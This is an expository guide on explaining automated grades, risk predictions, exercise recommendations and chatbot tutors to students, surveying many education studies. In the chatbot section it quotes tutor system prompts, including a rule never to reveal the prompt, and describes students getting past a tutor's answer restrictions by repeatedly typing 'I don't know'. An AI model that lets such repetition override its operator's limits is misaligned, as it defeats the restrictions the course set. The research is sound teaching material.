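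In the survey, a student whose wrong answer got a bad mark had an estimated 37.2% chance of answering the later version correctly, compared with 16.3% if the wrong answer got a good mark. An estimated 75% of students realized they had been wrong when the program marked them wrong, compared with 20% when it marked them right. Many interviewees skimmed or skipped the model answers once they had a good mark, and some who read them decided that their own wrong answer was close enough.

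Marking correct answers as wrong also reduced students' chance of later success in the survey, from 67.0% to 36.3%. But this effect disappeared in the interviews, where students had to talk through their reasoning. In 22 of the 23 cases where the later answer was wrong, the student still understood the code. Most of these students had reworded a good answer into a vague one. Li and colleagues therefore advise courses that aim for mastery to accept fewer wrong answers, even if that means rejecting more correct ones.

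These results complicate two pieces of advice from the earlier experiments. Kizilcec suggests explaining the procedure to people whose expectations the system has violated. That may protect trust, but the students who most need a warning are among those who are satisfied. Orgill and colleagues' statement encouraged students to reword a rejected answer and try again. Azad and colleagues found that allowing several attempts got more correct answers accepted but also more wrong ones, and the benefit isn't worth it for a student who stops reading after a wrong answer is accepted. A better instruction might be "Compare your answer with the model answer before you move on, even if you got full marks."

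### Does an explanation help students game the grader?

If students know how a grader works, they may write to raise their scores instead of trying to answer the question. This worry is reasonable for some graders. If essays score higher just for being longer, students who know this will pad their essays.

Secrecy doesn't offer much protection, though. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2020 news report about students who worked out that AI was grading their tests and found an easy way to cheat. In their interviews, 15 of 22 students thought that gaming the program would take at least as much effort as answering properly, and none reported having seen it work. The students who memorized model answers or piled up keywords did so partly because they lacked an explanation.

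The most relevant experiments come from recruitment. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues had 466 people record answers for a simulated job interview. One group expected a human evaluator, another expected an AI, and a third expected an AI and also read what it would assess, how and why. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had invented experiences or borrowed other people's, and how much they had honestly promoted their skills.

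The third group, which was given an explanation of the AI, behaved like the group with a human evaluator, so the explanation did not appear to encourage gaming. People facing an unexplained AI invented more and promoted themselves honestly less, each by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and felt more stress. The contrast between the two AI groups held up when the researchers tripled the performance bonus from $4 to $12 with 291 new participants. Explaining the evaluation to people who expected a human made no significant difference.

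The appendix to *From Opacity to Transparency* reports that the interview platform also scored applicants with software that analyzed their facial expressions. The group that invented the most got the highest average score, 61.4 out of 100, against 56.8 for each of the other two. The explanation apparently reduced dishonesty, but the software would still have favored the most dishonest group. If students discovered a similar pattern in an essay grader, they would have good reason to exploit it, and the remedy would be to fix the grader.

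The recruitment evidence is only moderately reassuring for schools. An applicant does one interview and leaves, while students submit work every week and compare notes. The study also didn't measure writing toward a known scoring rule, which is different from inventing a work history. And Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) concluded in *Is anybody listening?* that automatic evaluation might make applicants less deceptive, in which case there would be little extra dishonesty for an explanation to remove. Still, nothing in these experiments supports hiding from students what a grader assesses. It makes sense to be more careful about disclosing the exact weight of each feature.

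### Drafting a grade explanation

1. Ask before writing. Hsu and colleagues asked students what they thought happened between submitting an answer and getting feedback. A teacher can put the same question to one class and use the explanation to correct the commonest wrong belief. The right correction depends on the grader. "It does not look for keywords" was true of GPT-4 in Orgill and colleagues' course but would have been false of the older program.

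2. State what the program did to this grade, and check that the sentence is literally true. If a program adjusted the peers' grades, don't call the result "what your peers gave you".

3. Give the real reason for using the program. If it is there to save staff time, a claim about fairness is unlikely to survive the first bad grade.

4. Describe what earns credit, then test each sentence by imagining a student who acts on it. "Describe what the code achieves, not what each line does" would improve the answer. "Longer essays tend to score higher" would only improve the score, so the school should fix that problem before it uses the grader for marks that count.

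5. Give both kinds of error as counts, and tell the student what to do about each. This has a cost, since 13 of Hsu and colleagues' interviewees thought it unfair that some students get credit for wrong answers. But a student who doesn't know about those errors has no reason to check a good mark.

6. Name the person who will regrade the work and give a deadline. Students may use this route quite readily. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher reports that students challenge the AI long before they would challenge the teacher. The person regrading should not see the program's score first, because teachers seem to correct a harsh score less when it carries an AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. And since students can't reliably spot errors, staff should also regrade some work that nobody has contested.

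7. Split the text by when students need it. The general explanation belongs in the syllabus, where students can read it before they have a grade to be upset about. A short version goes with each grade, and details such as individual peers' grades go behind a link.

For the program that Hsu and colleagues studied, the short version might read:

"A computer program graded this answer so that you could see the result right away. It learned from answers that staff had graded in earlier terms. Some words count against you, so adding keywords can lower your score. The program marks about 10 in 100 correct answers as wrong, and about 15 in 100 wrong answers as correct. Whichever mark you got, it helps to compare your answer with the model answer. On exams, staff regrade every answer that the program marks wrong. If you still disagree, you can press 'Appeal', and the head teaching assistant will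 reply within a week."

Before using a draft like this, a teacher should try it on a few students who got lower marks than they expected and a few whose wrong answers were marked correct. Students in the first group can say whether the explanation sounds like an excuse. With the second group, the teacher can see whether students with good marks read as far as the instruction to check the mark. If they don't, that instruction should move to the top.

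## Explaining recommendations and risk predictions to students

Unlike a grade, a recommended exercise or a predicted failure is about work the student hasn't done yet, so explaining it can affect what the student does next as well as what they think of the system. More trust isn't always better, because a student who fully believes a prediction of failure may start studying or drop the course.

### What the student needs to know

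Whether a system has picked an exercise or predicted a failure, the student is likely to have much the same five questions. Here are possible answers for an invented course:

| Question | Recommended exercise | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Why am I getting this? | "To give you practice slightly above your current level." | "So that we can offer you help while there is still time to use it." |
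| What data did the program use? | "Your last 20 answers, and other students' answers to this exercise." | "Your quizzes and assignments up to Sunday." |
| How sure is it? | "Not very. Skip the exercise if it's too easy." | "About 40 in 100 students with records like yours passed." |
| What can I change? | "You can choose another exercise or a harder level." | "You can still take two quizzes and come to Thursday's session." |
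| Who else sees this? | "Nobody. Your teacher sees only which exercises you finish." | "Your tutor. The lecturer who grades the exam does not." |

A recommendation needs less explanation than a risk prediction because a student can try a recommended exercise and find out within minutes whether it was a good choice. Nobody can check a predicted failure until the exam results arrive. Any explanation of who sees the prediction also has to stay accurate, which is hard if the university uses the same predictions for other decisions.

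The certainty of a risk prediction is difficult to explain well to a student because a 40% chance of passing describes a group. Suppose the course has records of 50 earlier students with similar records at this point, and 20 of them passed. If those 50 are a random sample of such students, the usual 95% range for the true pass rate is 0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 26% to 54%. With 200 earlier students and the same pass rate, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Even if the true rate were known to be exactly 40%, this student could still be among the 40 in 100 who pass or the 60 who fail. "About 40 in 100 students with records like yours passed" makes that easier to see than "You have a 40% chance."

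It is also hard to tell students what they can change, since the things that predict a pass don't necessarily cause one. In a Dutch programming course, students who did all the online exercises averaged 6.8 out of 10, while the others averaged 4.8. Part of that gap is presumably because hard-working students both do the exercises and study for the exam, so it would be wrong to tell a student that doing the exercises will raise their grade by two points. It is safer to suggest only what a teacher would recommend without the prediction.

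### One prediction, three messages

Suppose the program gives a student a 40% chance of passing an introductory programming course, halfway through the term. The university could send any of these:

- Bare score: "Your predicted chance of passing Introduction to Programming is 40%."
- Score with reasons: "Your predicted chance of passing Introduction to Programming is 40%. The main reasons are that you have taken one of the four quizzes and that you open fewer course pages than most students."
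- Invitation: "There is still time to get help with Introduction to Programming. Thursday's session at 3 p.m. covers loops and functions, which make up half the exam. Reply to this email for a place. We're writing because a program compared your quizzes and assignments up to Sunday with those of earlier students. About 40 in 100 students with records like yours passed. The program can't tell how much you study offline, so it may be wrong about you. Only you and your tutor can see the estimate, and it doesn't affect your grade."

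Students can do almost nothing with the bare score. Its only obvious use is in deciding whether to drop the course. Dropping it may be sensible before the refund deadline, but some students will do so because they read 40% as a judgment of their ability.

Even if the reasons accurately explain the prediction, a worried student will read them as advice to take more quizzes and open more pages. Taking more quizzes probably helps. Opening more pages takes a few clicks and might raise the score without teaching the student anything, much as padding an essay raises some automated grades.

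The invitation offers one easy next step, which students can take even if they disagree with the prediction. But it is about nine times as long as the score alone, and many students will stop reading after the first few lines, so the session comes before the prediction. The invitation also works only if there are places on Thursday.

These are guesses about how students would react. None of the studies below tests the three messages against one another.

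### Recommendations with a real reason, an empty one or none

*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 2022) tested explanations of recommended exercises with 37 students aged 13 to 18 on a math website. The site rated students and exercises the way chess federations rate players. A correct answer raised the student's rating and lowered the exercise's. The site selected the seven exercises with ratings closest to a point slightly above the student's, estimated from similar students' results how many attempts each would take, and recommended the three with the lowest estimates.

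Every student did five exercises and saw new recommendations after each. Chance decided what came with them:

- 12 students read that the exercise matched their level and how many attempts they would probably need. A chart showed how many their peers had needed.
- 12 students got a placebo, a sentence that looked like an explanation but carried no information. It gave as the reason that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation.
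- 13 students learned only that the site recommended the exercise.

Students with the real explanation scored higher on a combined measure of trust than those with the placebo (p = 0.013) or no explanation (p = 0.014). But the real explanation made no significant difference to students' answers to a single question about their trust in the recommendations.

The combined measure makes the result look stronger than it is. It averages students' beliefs about the site's competence, goodwill and honesty with their intention to return and how transparent they found the site. An explanation that students notice will almost inevitably raise perceived transparency, even if it doesn't raise trust. The belief scores alone were also higher with the explanation than with the placebo (p = 0.030) or no explanation (p = 0.038), but these p-values come from one-sided tests, which look for a change in only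 one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values, putting them above 0.05.

Students who got no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those who got the real one (p = 0.007) or the placebo (p = 0.039). The placebo, a sentence that explained nothing, apparently increased reliance, though it didn't raise trust on any of the measures. Ooge and colleagues suggest that students without an explanation may instead have gone back to the full list of exercises because its difficulty labels were informative. With a dozen students in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

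A high acceptance rate doesn't show that an explanation has informed students. Vague statements of purpose, such as "We recommend exercises to support your learning," are especially suspect because they contain little more information than a placebo explanation but might still get students to accept more recommendations, both good and bad.

A larger experiment suggests that explanations can also improve learning without increasing acceptance. Dai, Takami and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond recommendation acceptance*, studied 276 high school students who used a math recommender. Explanations improved the students' learning and their opinion of the system, but didn't lead them to solve more quizzes. The explanations included information about students' own progress, so they may have helped by making students more aware of what they still had to learn.

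In a follow-up study, Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2024) showed a series of prototypes to 12 adolescents and to teachers and other education professionals in Belgium. They presented the work, *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, in March 2025. One chart explained why the site had chosen an exercise. It showed all the exercises on a topic as dots and had a label for the student's level. All six adolescents who tried it found the dots unclear at first. One thought the dots were other students and concluded that the site was comparing everyone's levels. Some hadn't read the text above the chart, and one of them said the text "looked too serious".

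A second chart got a better response. This "what-if" explanation showed how far the student's level would rise if they solved the recommended exercises. Two of the six called it motivating because it gave them a goal. In the final version, students set the difficulty with a slider and could see the effect before they started. These are opinions from a few people, and Ooge and colleagues present them as preliminary.

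A what-if chart is fairly safe for recommendations, because the site calculates the student's level itself and can work out how a correct answer will change it. Such a chart would be much riskier for predictions of failure. "If you take the next two quizzes, your chance of passing rises to 60%" sounds like a promise about the exam, but the prediction may be based only on the fact that students who take quizzes pass more often.

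### Hints that explain themselves

An explanation also has no effect unless students see it. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) added explanations to a tutoring program that gives students hints as they learn an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes. A button under each hint led to as many as six pages on why the student was getting the hint and how the program had chosen it.

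Whether the explanations helped students depended on personality. Less conscientious students learned more with the explanations than without them, while highly conscientious students learned less. Students who don't much enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call low need for cognition, spent less time on the explanations, so some of the students who could have benefited were unlikely to look at them.

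Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tried to fix this in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They recruited university students who scored low on both traits. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened along with the hint, and if they closed it within 27 seconds, a box encouraged them to keep reading. The other 16 had the original button.

Only 7 of the 16 students with the button ever pressed it, and 3 went past the first page. In the other group, 14 of 20 read further pages. That group also learned more. Between a test before the session and one after it, their scores rose on average by 70% of the marks they had missed on the first test, compared with 20% for the students with the button.

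That difference is 2.88 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large, so the result needs repeating with more than 36 students before anyone relies on it. Bahel and colleagues also found that students who spent more time on the explanations tended to learn more. But they pooled the two groups, and the group that saw more explanations also learned more, so the correlation could appear even if extra reading made no difference within either group. Among the students with the button, the two who spent the most time reading explanations learned very little.

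The practical details are easier to believe. Of the nine students who never pressed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button and two didn't want the distraction. The box mostly failed, since seven of the ten students who got it dismissed it. Students who had the page opened for them tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

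A one-sentence explanation beside the hint might keep most of the benefit without covering half the screen. Bahel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hostetter and colleagues in which a tutoring program gave students one-sentence reasons to follow a suggestion. The reasons depended on whether the student cared more about learning or about finishing quickly, and they improved learning. They are similar to purpose explanations, but they cover a single suggestion rather than the whole system.

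### Dashboards and alerts

Most studies of telling students about predictions test a whole dashboard or alert, not the explanation in it. If students improve, the cause could be the weekly reminder, the comparison with classmates or the offer of help.

A randomized trial in the Dutch programming course mentioned above included 556 first-year students. The university offered 276 of them a dashboard, linked in a weekly email, that showed their predicted grade, whether they were likely to pass, how certain that prediction was, and their progress compared with the rest of the year. Students with access scored slightly higher on online quizzes (by 0.16 standard deviations), but the trial found no clear improvement on the final exam, where the estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations. Since the trial was only large enough to detect an effect of about 0.23, a small benefit remains possible.

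This is roughly what one would expect if the earlier two-point gap mostly reflected how hard-working the students were. The researchers offer other explanations, such as everyone catching up just before the exam. Interest in the dashboard also faded, from nearly 200 students opening it in the second week to about 75 a week from the fourth week on.

The predictions may have been poor as well. The researchers had trained their model on students who had to do the online assignments, but the assignments were optional in the year of the trial. The researchers suggest showing students their actual progress instead of a predicted grade, which they think would increase students' trust in the dashboard.

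A much larger trial, reported in 2025, involved 8,745 learners in an online course on supply chain analytics. A third had no dashboard, a third had one that compared their progress with that of earlier learners and added general encouragement, and the rest had the same dashboard with specific advice on what to do next. Of the learners who got the advice, 18.1% paid to work toward a certificate, compared with 15.7% in each of the other groups. Average grades did not differ significantly.

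This trial comes closest to testing the wording, since two of the groups saw the same charts with different messages. But the dashboard didn't show a predicted grade, and the messages gave advice more than explanations. Paying for a certificate is also an odd measure of success. It benefits whoever sells the course, but the certificate required a grade of 60%, and paying learners averaged below 40% in all three groups. Only paying learners took the exam, so the advice may have lowered a group's average by drawing in weaker students.

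*Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies and found no good evidence that dashboards improve achievement, though they seem to increase participation. Many of the studies compared students who used a dashboard with those who didn't, and keen students are more likely to use one. This problem also affects the review, which credits the Dutch trial with a small improvement in the pass rate. The trial's own analysis found no improvement after allowing for which students had chosen to open the dashboard.

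Their review also includes a trial by Valle and colleagues with 125 students, which tested one dashboard that described students' progress and another that made predictions. The descriptive one raised final exam results by 0.28 standard deviations and the predictive one by 0.14. The trial was too small for that difference to mean much, but it gives no reason to think that predictions help.

Encouraging results tend to come from weaker study designs. Ramaswami, Susnjak and Mathrani built a dashboard that explains its predictions and suggests changes students could make (*Effectiveness of a Learning Analytics Dashboard for Increasing Student Engagement Levels*, 2023). Students became more active right after using it, but they may have opened it because they were already about to study. Dai, Lin and colleagues had feedback experts design emails to students whom a model had identified as at risk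 (*Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, 2025). Within two weeks, more than 30% of these students visited course activities they hadn't used before, though some would presumably have done so anyway. Those who answered a survey were generally satisfied with the emails, but they were only about 9% of the students at risk.

*Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (TASO, 2024) describes randomized trials of such alerts at two English universities, Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam. TASO, a research center for English higher education, commissioned the trials because there was almost no British evidence on whether contacting at-risk students helps them do better. The contact can be an email with links to support services or a phone call from a tutor. Trials like these can help a university decide whether to contact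 students, but they provide little evidence on how to explain the prediction, because a friendly call from a tutor may help a student who never hears about the prediction.

### When a score makes itself come true

A student who sees a prediction such as "40%" may do worse because of it. The best experiment on this risk, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023), recruited 566 people online, not students, to play borrowers in an investment game. An investor can keep 10 units of money or give them to the borrower, in which case they triple to 30 and the borrower decides how much to pay back. A program used each borrower's questionnaire answers to predict whether they would pay back more than 10, which would give the investor a profit.

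Borrowers who learned about the predictions stated what they would repay under each of the two possible predictions before finding out which one they had received. This let Bauer and Gill see how people responded to wrong predictions without faking any.

| What the borrower learned | Mean repayment |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 |
| Program predicted more than 10, and the investor knew | 13.45 |
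| Program predicted 10 or less, but the investor didn't know | 10.45 |
| Program predicted 10 or less, and the investor knew but invested anyway | 9.13 |
| Human experts predicted 10 or less, and the investor knew but invested anyway | 12.03 |

Repayments moved toward the program's prediction, whether it was favorable or unfavorable. The effect came mainly from borrowers whose prediction didn't match their answer to a separate survey question about how readily they return favors. Among borrowers who seemed inclined to repay, a prediction that they would not repay lowered repayments from 13.73 to 9.49. Among the others, a favorable prediction raised repayments from 9.41 to 12.46. Predictions that matched the survey answer made no significant difference.

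Bauer and Gill propose two reasons. The score may act as an anchor, an initial idea of what is normal that people don't adjust enough. And if an investor goes ahead despite a bad prediction, the borrower can tell themselves that the investor never expected much. That excuse seemed to work less well when the prediction came from human experts, because borrowers believed that investors took experts more seriously and so saw investing anyway as a kindness to repay.

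Students differ from borrowers in ways that probably weaken the effect. Students who stop working mostly hurt themselves, so they have less need for an excuse, and they can't pass an exam just by deciding to. Anchoring could still affect them if they come to see their predicted grade as normal. The Dutch trial is mildly reassuring because it found no average harm among real students who saw their predicted grades for eight weeks. But that average wouldn't show whether high predictions encouraged some students while low ones discouraged others.

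If the effect does occur in a course, it will be hard to notice. Suppose 100 students each have a 40% chance of passing, and a discouraging message makes 5 of the 40 who would have passed give up. A model trained on the results will give similar students a 35% chance next year. If a better message had instead helped 15 more students pass, the pass rate would have been 55%, and the 40% prediction would have looked like a mistake. A university that judged its alerts by the accuracy of the predictions would therefore prefer the discouraging message, even though it lowered the pass rate.

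Bauer and Gill suggest several remedies, although they didn't test them. People could check and correct their data before the program scores them. A student, for example, might get a reminder on Friday to check the quiz records that the program will use on Sunday. People could also learn that the score is only a probability, and anyone who overrides a score could explain why. A tutor who offers a student a place in an advanced group despite a poor prediction might add, "Your last assignment was much better than your quizzes," so that the student doesn't take the offer as a sign of low expectations.

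The wording should also describe the student's work rather than the student. In the tutoring program that Conati and colleagues studied, one explanation page is headed "Why am I predicted to be lower learning?" The program could instead show this message to a student who hasn't tried one of its tools: "You haven't used this tool yet, and it may help with this problem."

A more drastic option is to put the number behind a link, like the individual peers' grades in a grade explanation. The invitation above would still work without the sentence about 40 in 100 students. Anyone who needs the number could still find it, for example to decide whether to drop the course before they have to pay for it.

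A university can test whether including the estimate does harm by sending half of its at-risk students the invitation with the estimate and the other half the same invitation without it, then comparing how many pass.

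## Telling students what a chatbot tutor is for

Whatever its purpose, a chatbot tutor looks much the same to students, who see an empty box and can type anything into it, including tonight's homework. A school decides what its grading engine or dropout model does and then explains it to students, but students decide what to use a chatbot for each time they send a message. Explaining a chatbot's purpose can therefore affect its use more directly, by influencing what students ask for.

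### Four places to state the purpose

An instructor can state a chatbot tutor's purpose in the syllabus, on the chatbot's first screen, in the system prompt (hidden instructions the model receives before the student's first message) and in its replies to requests outside that purpose. The examples below are for an invented beginner Python course whose weekly exercises count toward the grade.

The syllabus has room for exclusions, errors and a person to ask:

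"The course tutor is a chatbot that helps you learn to write your own programs. It can explain an idea, help you find a bug or give you a hint when you're stuck. Don't use it to write code that you hand in, because you will take the exam without it. It sometimes explains things wrongly, so check its explanations by running the code. Your instructor can read your conversations but doesn't grade them. For extensions and questions about grades, write to the course office."

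Most students will read this in the first week, if at all, and need it much later. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, found that nearly 60% of a semester's use of one biochemistry tutor fell in a single exam week. The first screen is in front of students at that point, but it has to be short:

"This tutor explains ideas and helps you find bugs. It doesn't write answers to graded exercises. Paste your code and describe what you expected it to do."

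The last sentence is there because a student who doesn't know how to begin is likely to paste the exercise.

The system prompt is the only one of the four that works on the model instead of the student:

"Your purpose is to help beginners learn to write their own Python programs. Explain ideas, help students find bugs and give one hint at a time. You may show short examples that solve a different problem, but don't write code that completes any of the attached graded exercises. If a student says 'I don't know', give a smaller hint or a simpler example, not the answer. If a request is outside your purpose, say so, offer the closest thing you can do and say who else can help. If students ask what you are for, tell them."

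The second half of this prompt avoids some weaknesses of real tutor prompts. Kobler and colleagues print the prompts of two tutors from the biochemistry course. Both tell the model to refuse other topics politely and never to reveal the prompt, but neither tells it to say where else a student might get help. One also tells the model to give the answer to students who are "completely unable to respond", so a student can get the answer by repeatedly typing "I don't know".

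Finally, suppose that a student asks for a complete solution to Exercise 4. The tutor might reply:

"I can't write Exercise 4 for you, because it counts toward your grade. If you paste what you have, I can help you find the next step. I can also show you how a similar loop works on a different list. You can get help from a person in the Tuesday lab."

This message reaches exactly the students who use the tutor for something other than its purpose, at the moment they do it. It is also the message they are most likely to resent.

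### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Most chatbot tutors run on a model from a large AI company, whose rules affect what an instructor can write in the prompt. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's rules for its model, Claude. An operator, meaning whoever builds a product on the model, can limit Claude to the product's core use without giving a reason. But whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. An instructor can therefore keep the prompt secret, but students should still be able to find out the tutor's limits.

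The same document has a rule against giving people a weaker version of what they asked for without telling them. This matters for tutors because they are meant to give less help than the model could. A tutor that answers a request for code with a vague hint, as if it could do no better, would break the rule. In the reply above, the tutor follows it by saying that it is holding back and why.

Askell and Carlsmith also consider reliance good if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and then Claude should simply write it. This changes if the person wants to improve their own skills. A model can't tell from a bare request for a Python function whether the user is a student or an office worker who needs a script. A system prompt that states the chatbot's purpose can provide this context, so a purpose statement may do more good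 by informing the model than by informing the student.

Similarly, under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the model should obey developers and users except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. A framework called the chain of command determines which instructions apply. The Model Spec's examples of harmful instructions concern violence and self-harm, not homework, so a student who asks ordinary ChatGPT for a finished program will presumably get one unless somebody has given the model a narrower purpose.

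### Study modes

Study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, lets students give ChatGPT that narrower purpose themselves. It asks guiding questions, works through problems in steps and checks what the student has understood. According to OpenAI's help page, a student turns it on by typing "@study" or picking it from a menu. Students can also turn it off in the middle of a conversation, which OpenAI advertised as flexibility. BGR ran a more critical headline, *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI offered parents and administrators no way to lock students into the mode at launch. Anthropic had introduced a similar Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025.

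A switch for study mode informs students well, because anyone who turns it off at eleven at night knows what it was for and has decided against it. Its weakness is that it lets students make that choice late at night, when they are likely to choose badly.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two changes that address the timing. OpenAI now gives users it believes are under 18 a separate version of ChatGPT, in which they or their parents can set "Study Hours" during which study mode is on by default. A teenager can thus choose study mode in advance, although the announcement doesn't specify whether they can still turn it off during those hours. The other change is a homework reminder, a purpose message that points teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. The announcement gives no figures on how they respond to it.

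The reminder depends on recognizing shortcuts, which is difficult. Kobler and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate how far students' conversations depended on assignments. GPT-5's estimate was 72% for a tool that quizzed students on past exam questions, but human raters found such dependence in 7% of its conversations. OpenAI's detector may well be better, but with a similar error, the reminder would mostly interrupt students who were practicing.

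### Intended and actual use in five tools

Kobler and colleagues analyzed 500 conversations, containing 12,650 messages, to compare intended with actual use. Four hundred of the conversations were with four restricted tutors: the two in biochemistry, the exam-practice tool in medical sciences, and one that helped data science students reflect on their progress. The other 100 came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework.

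In the unrestricted assistant, 92.0% of conversations were answer-seeking and 2.0% exploratory. In the restricted tutors, the figures were 66.5% and 15.5%. The rest were mixed.

These categories come from a "learning orientation index". GPT-5 labels each student message as exploratory (asking how, why or what if) or solution-seeking (asking for a direct answer, a formula or code), with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The index is the sum of the scores for exploratory messages divided by the sum for all messages. For example, if a student sends one exploratory message with a score of 0.8 and two solution-seeking ones with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the index is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.33.

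A student can have a low index without misusing the tool. "What does range(5) return?" is a request for a direct answer, but a student might ask it while fixing their own program. The exam-practice tool had the lowest average index, 0.13, although Kobler and colleagues think students used it as its designers intended, by asking for practice questions. The unrestricted assistant scored 0.15, but that course had encouraged students to use it for everything, so much of the 92.0% may also have been within its purpose.

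A second measure, the "scaffolding resistance score", captures something closer to misuse. Scaffolding is guidance that stops short of the answer, such as a hint or a leading question. GPT-5 identifies each piece of guidance and classifies the student's response. Accepting the guidance counts as 0, a mixed response as 0.25, bypassing it as 0.5, and resisting it, for example by demanding the answer, as 1. The score is the average of these values. A student who gets ten hints, follows five, bypasses three and responds to the other two by demanding the answer scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.35.

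The researchers based these weights on their own teaching experience and did not fit them to data on learning. If bypassing a hint counted as much as demanding the answer, the same student would score 0.5. The labels are more reliable than the weights. For learning orientation, GPT-5's label matched a human rater's 72% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 59% of the time. Both raters helped write the paper, though, so they may share a view of what good questions look like.

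The paper reports that 49.0% of students' responses ignored the guidance, 20.8% reworded the question to get around it and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. These are probably percentages of the cases where a student resisted or bypassed the guidance, because GPT-5 had to name a strategy only in those cases. If they were percentages of all responses, the weights above would produce a resistance score of more than 0.5, but the average was about 0.23. If this reading is right, a rough calculation suggests that students ignored about a fifth of the guidance they got, rather than half.

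Kobler and colleagues conclude that the way a course deploys a chatbot predicts how students use it better than the chatbot's design does. Their data can't show this, because the only unrestricted assistant was also the only one that was part of the weekly coursework, while all four restricted tutors were optional. The effect of the restrictions therefore can't be separated from the effect of the deployment. The courses also differed in subject, students and type of assignment, and programming homework gives students more reason to ask for code than a reflection exercise does.

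The two biochemistry tutors make a better comparison because the same students used both. The stricter one, which required questions before explanations, met twice as much resistance (0.33 against 0.16). But it was used in the second half of the course, when the material was different and the students were tired and closer to their exams. Finding out whether strictness causes resistance would have required giving each tutor to a random half of the class at the same time.

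### Students who know the purpose and ask for answers anyway

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied a chatbot in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. The chatbot's system prompt told it to use questions and partial hints and to avoid final answers and complete proof steps. Even so, 51 of the 106 students who used it opened at least one session by asking for a full solution or an answer they could hand in.

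The label describes only a student's first message, and the rest of the session could be different. In one example, the student started with a problem, answered the chatbot's guiding question with "I don't know, tell me", and got the next step. The student then wrote "Tell me the answer" and got the step after that. In another, the student asked for a solution but promised to try to make sense of it. An interviewee said they had asked for the answer to an old bonus problem because they hadn't understood it, which most instructors would probably welcome. The figure of 51 is fairly stable, since a second version of the labeling instructions gave the same total, but the two versions disagreed about six students.

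These students seem unlikely to have misunderstood what the chatbot was for, and a study of younger students suggests the same. In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) asked ninth-graders at three German schools to choose their goals before they used a math chatbot to prepare for an exam. About 83% wanted step-by-step examples and 70% wanted to check their understanding. Only 12% chose "just give me the final solutions".

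The researchers then had an AI model label the requests of the study's 98 students. On average, a quarter of a student's requests were for a finished solution and three quarters were for help with their own work. Requests to check an answer or an idea made up 16%, and at least half of the students made none. Students who wanted explanations or wanted to check their understanding weren't significantly more likely to ask for that kind of help. Only wanting the final solutions predicted what students asked for. Of the requests from students with that goal, 46% were for finished solutions, compared with 19% for the others.

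These results are provisional because human experts haven't finished checking the labels. The percentages for the goals also fit a total of 76 students, not 98, which would mean that only nine asked for final solutions. Teenagers who pick goals on a screen in class, during a study, may also pick what sounds good rather than what they actually want.

If the pattern holds, most of these students would already agree with a message about the tutor's purpose. The message might work better if it told them what to type. For example, "Explain your answer and ask the tutor to find the mistake" gives students a specific way to check their understanding.

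### Two courses with mostly intended use

The best evidence that students can use a tutor largely as its designers intended comes from a cybersecurity course at Arizona State University. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 142,526 messages that 309 students sent to a tutor instructed to guide them by asking questions. Only 3.5% of the messages were requests for a full solution. In most messages, students sought help with debugging or checking an approach (34.7%), shared code and observations (21.8%) or asked how to carry out a particular step (17.2%, including some requests for pieces of code).

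This result may make the class's chatbot use look better than it was. The 309 students were volunteers from a class of 720, and they had agreed to let researchers read their conversations. The course banned other AI tools, but the researchers couldn't check whether students obeyed. The tutor had no access to the solutions, so a student who wanted one had good reason to ask another chatbot, where the researchers wouldn't see the request.

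When one student in this course asked for a complete script, the tutor also gave the kind of reply described earlier, saying that working through the problem step by step was crucial for learning. According to Tompkins and colleagues, students who didn't get solutions tended to ask again, often with frustration. There is no record of how often a refusal worked.

*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026), a smaller study, comes closest to evaluating a message about a tutor's purpose. The researchers introduced a Python tutor to 39 business students with a short video about its purpose and use, followed by a presentation in class. The most common of the 304 interactions they analyzed were requests to explain a concept (61), and the researchers conclude that students used the tutor as intended. But the second most common were requests to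 write the code (47), and another 23 were unrelated to the course, such as a question about the weather.

The studies seem to disagree wildly about how often students ask for answers:

| Study | What it counted | Share seeking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kobler and colleagues, unrestricted assistant | Conversations | 92.0% |
| Kobler and colleagues, restricted tutors | Conversations | 66.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Students with at least one such session | 48% |
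| Abdelghani and colleagues | Requests, averaged over students | 25% |
| Groher and colleagues | Interactions | 15% |
| Tompkins and colleagues | Messages | 3.5% |

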